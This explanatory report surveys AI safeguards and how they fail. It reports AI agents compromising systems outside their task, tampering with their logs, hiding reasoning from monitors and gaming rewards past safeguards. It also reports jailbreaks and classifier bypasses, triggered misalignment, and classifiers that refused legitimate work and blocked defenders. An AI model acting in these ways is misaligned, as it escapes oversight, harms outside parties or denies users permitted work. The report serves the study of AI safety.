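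| Safeguard | Removes the ability? | Changes the tendency? | Blocks use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | No | Yes, until further training weakens it | Only through the model's own refusals |
| Unlearning | Meant to, but mostly suppresses it | Not its purpose | While the suppression lasts |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | No | No | Yes |
| System prompts | No | Yes, while the prompt is in place | No |
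| Monitors | No | No | Only if a person or program acts on the alarm |

Refusal training and unlearning change the model's parameters, so anyone who steals or downloads the model also gets these safeguards. Classifiers, system prompts and monitors are separate from the model, and whoever runs it can remove them.

### Refusal training and unlearning

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves in place the knowledge needed to fulfil them. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss-120b's refusals to nearly zero without harming its general ability. Maini and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on school mathematics also weakened their refusals, which shows that people can do this by accident.

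In unlearning, a more ambitious safeguard, the developer trains a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject and normally on everything else, for example by disrupting its internal activity whenever the subject comes up. The model may then score close to chance on tests of that subject. But a fairly small change to the parameters can spoil the answers without erasing the knowledge, and retraining often brings it back quickly. Shilov and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues both found that models regained unlearned knowledge much sooner than they learned knowledge that had been filtered out of their training data, and even unrelated fine-tuning could restore what had been unlearned.

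Unlearning is more useful when customers cannot retrain the model. Unlike filtering, it can also make the model less likely to use dangerous information in its prompt.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

Classifiers are separate systems that examine a user's request, the model's answer or both, and stop the answer if it looks dangerous. Attackers try to get round them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The most serious are universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of dangerous questions.

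Anthropic trains what it calls constitutional classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. That version also added 23.7 percent to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percent.

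Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper system, which works like this:

1. While the model writes, a probe reads its internal activity and scores how likely the exchange is to be harmful. A probe is a simple formula that adds up the activity with learned weights.
2. If the score passes a threshold, as it does for about 5.5 percent of traffic, a larger classifier reads the request and answer together.
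3. The software combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier, and uses the result to decide whether to stop the answer.

The probe adds almost no computation because it reads activity that the model has already computed. In one worked example, it needed about 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate model. It also makes different mistakes from the larger classifier, so the two together catch more than either alone.

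Outside testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a bypass as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost, earlier design = 100 | Serious bypasses per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
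|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious bypass, and none that worked on all eight questions. The saving in computation is clear, but the gain in protection is less certain, because at the earlier design's rate the same number of attempts would have produced 3.7 serious bypasses on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. A paid search by outside testers can also miss what a more determined attacker would find. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and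 automated tools.

Wrongful refusals are rare, since the system refused only 0.05 percent of all queries, including any that deserved refusal. Anthropic describes this as an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent. However, when Cunningham and colleagues ran the earlier design for comparison, it refused only 0.073 percent, so the drop by that measure is about a third.

Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful. Two methods that worked on the earlier design reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74 percent to 49 percent with one method and 32 percent with the other. Since the loss differed between the methods, an attacker might find another that reduces accuracy less.

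### Classifiers for cyber skill

Cybersecurity is harder to police than weapons because programmers look for flaws in software every day. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms, and the parameters of both contained the skill of finding such flaws. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had classifiers that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted organisations, ran without the cyber classifiers.

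With its classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's cyber tests, though the tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

Within days of the release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both forms of the model for all users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, so the bypass had not exposed any skill unique to Fable 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases and restored access to Fable 5 on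 1 July. A developer could not have suspended an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, or added a classifier to their copies.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless or low-risk material. Anthropic says the jailbreaks reported by the end of June reached only such material. It also accepts that it probably can't make a model impossible to jailbreak, and aims to make serious jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them widely.

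This caution inconvenienced users. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers triggered in just under 5 percent of sessions. A session can contain many queries, so this figure is not comparable with the 0.05 percent above. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, a mistake Anthropic has since fixed. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85 percent in August, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) adds that some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer cyber interventions per session after a September update. These cuts suggest that the original settings blocked a lot of legitimate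 work, but they do not show how many harmful requests the looser settings let through.

### Production prompts and tools

The strongest evidence that safeguards can restrain a model's own misbehaviour comes from OpenAI. After its models broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test that measures how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises systems outside its task. It compared the light, generic instructions it gives research models with the system prompts and surrounding software of its products. The prompts and software of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could each reduce the rate of such compromises to less than 1 percent of the rate under the generic instructions.

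This is a very large effect for a measure that does not change the model's parameters. The model could still carry out the attack but was much less likely to. OpenAI calls the Codex experiments preliminary and does not give the original rate, which makes the remaining risk hard to judge. If half of 1,200 agents would otherwise attack outside systems under research conditions, a 100-fold reduction would still leave six on average. Those six could draw in others, since agents shared what they found through a message board in July, though they would draw in fewer than 600 would.

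OpenAI also tested auto-review, in which a second model examines any action that needs special permission before the agent takes it. The reviewer can block the action or ask the user. In each rollout tested from the July incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. That may be enough if the first flag stops the agent, but it is less reassuring if the agent can carry on and try something else.

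None of these protections was running in July. OpenAI says its research workloads often lack the safeguards it uses in products, and a classifier that blocks hacking would have blocked much of the test. Auto-review could avoid this problem, because it can allow an attack on the intended target and stop one on somebody else's network.

### Monitors and the people who answer them

OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident closely, so it is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI previously focused this monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research runs. The monitoring now covers RL training and evaluations of OpenAI's leading models, and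 the company aims to extend it to every workload in which a model has tools.

Better detection would not have fixed everything, since staff traced an alert to the agents' message board in June and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's new rules give staff 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

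Monitoring requires records that the agent cannot alter. Some of the July agents tried to erase or tamper with their logs, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed what reached its graders or monitors. Monitoring a model's reasoning also requires that the reasoning be honest, which protecting the logs cannot guarantee.

### Misbehaviour behind a trigger

Safety training can appear to remove a bad tendency while leaving it in place in certain situations. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conditional misalignment*, using models that had learned emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad behaviour spreads to unrelated settings. They tested three common remedies: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

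In most of the experiments, the bad examples were programs with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on them with one of the remedies, then sampled 100 answers to each of eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. They also repeated the questions with a cue from the training data, such as an instruction to format the answer like code. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice or extreme opinions.

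| Training | Ordinary questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% flawed code mixed with good conversations | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, flawed code, then 10,000 good examples | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, flawed code that users had requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing in good examples hid the problem most thoroughly. Even when 90 percent of the data was flawed code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. Good training afterwards worked much better, leaving a misbehaviour rate of 0.41 percent, mostly from two of the eight questions. In the original study of emergent misalignment, GPT-4o trained on flawed code with no remedy gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and 65 percent with cues. So the remedies reduced misbehaviour even when a cue was present.

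The last row resembles inoculation prompting, because the request gives the model an innocent reason for writing bad code. Inoculation itself could leave surprising triggers. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that normally makes it adopt the persona of Hitler, with an added prompt about taking on unexpected characters. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without that prompt, but they did so almost every time with it, compared with 31 percent of the time for models trained without inoculation. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in some models. The wording matters a good deal, since a different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers.

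These experiments used small-scale fine-tuning on worked examples, not RL, and two features of ordinary RL seem to help. First, the model learns from its own answers. In a test about giving false answers to trivia questions, the exact inoculation prompt triggered misalignment 11.6 percent of the time after GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6 percent after it was trained on another model's. Second, RL usually includes written reasoning. In a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, training on reasoning as well as answers lowered the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent.

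A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, summarised by Dubiński and colleagues, also provides some evidence from realistic RL. In models that had learned to reward hack, inoculation reduced wider misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. Ordinary safety training on conversations eliminated this misalignment on tests that resembled conversations but left up to 70 percent of it on some agentic tests, so an auditor who only chatted with the model would have missed it.

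A rare trigger is hard to find by sampling. Suppose a cue appears in one prompt in 10,000 and causes misbehaviour a quarter of the time. A tester who tries 1,000 ordinary prompts has about a 2.5 percent chance of seeing the problem, yet a service that handles a million prompts a day would produce about 25 cases daily. A developer that knows which training data was bad can include similar cues in its tests, but if an exploit went unnoticed in training, nobody knows what cue to look for. The cue may also be common in use, since a model that learned to cheat in coding environments is most likely to meet similar conditions when customers use it to write code.

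### When safeguards block the defenders

While investigating the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff wanted AI models to work out what had happened from the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models. As Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains, the analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on their own computers. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and no stolen credentials left their systems.

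Meanwhile, the attacking agents had been running with their safeguards off. Willison calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting people's ability to secure software. Hugging Face says the experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, but it advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

Vetted access, such as Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 to selected defenders, is a remedy only for organisations that have already joined, because a company under attack cannot wait for approval. Open-weight models also limit how much classifiers can achieve against attackers. AISI found in July that these models were only a few months behind closed models on cyber tasks. If that gap persists, blocking a skill in a closed model gives defenders only a few months to prepare before attackers can find similar skill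 in an open-weight one.

### Models that stay inside the company

Some people who build the strongest models doubt that current safeguards can contain them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models are safe to release, and that the models have been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

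Two of the concerns Mills reports bear directly on exploration. RL is driving much of the progress, but as models improve they also get better at gaming their rewards, including by getting round safeguards when that raises the score. Monitoring may also be getting harder, since sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. Mills gives no rates or test results, so the report is better evidence of what staff believe than of how often safeguards fail, although these staff have seen models that outsiders cannot test.

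OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow more security work.

One proposal is to keep future leading models for internal use. That would stop the public from misusing them directly, but as an Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face was also internal.
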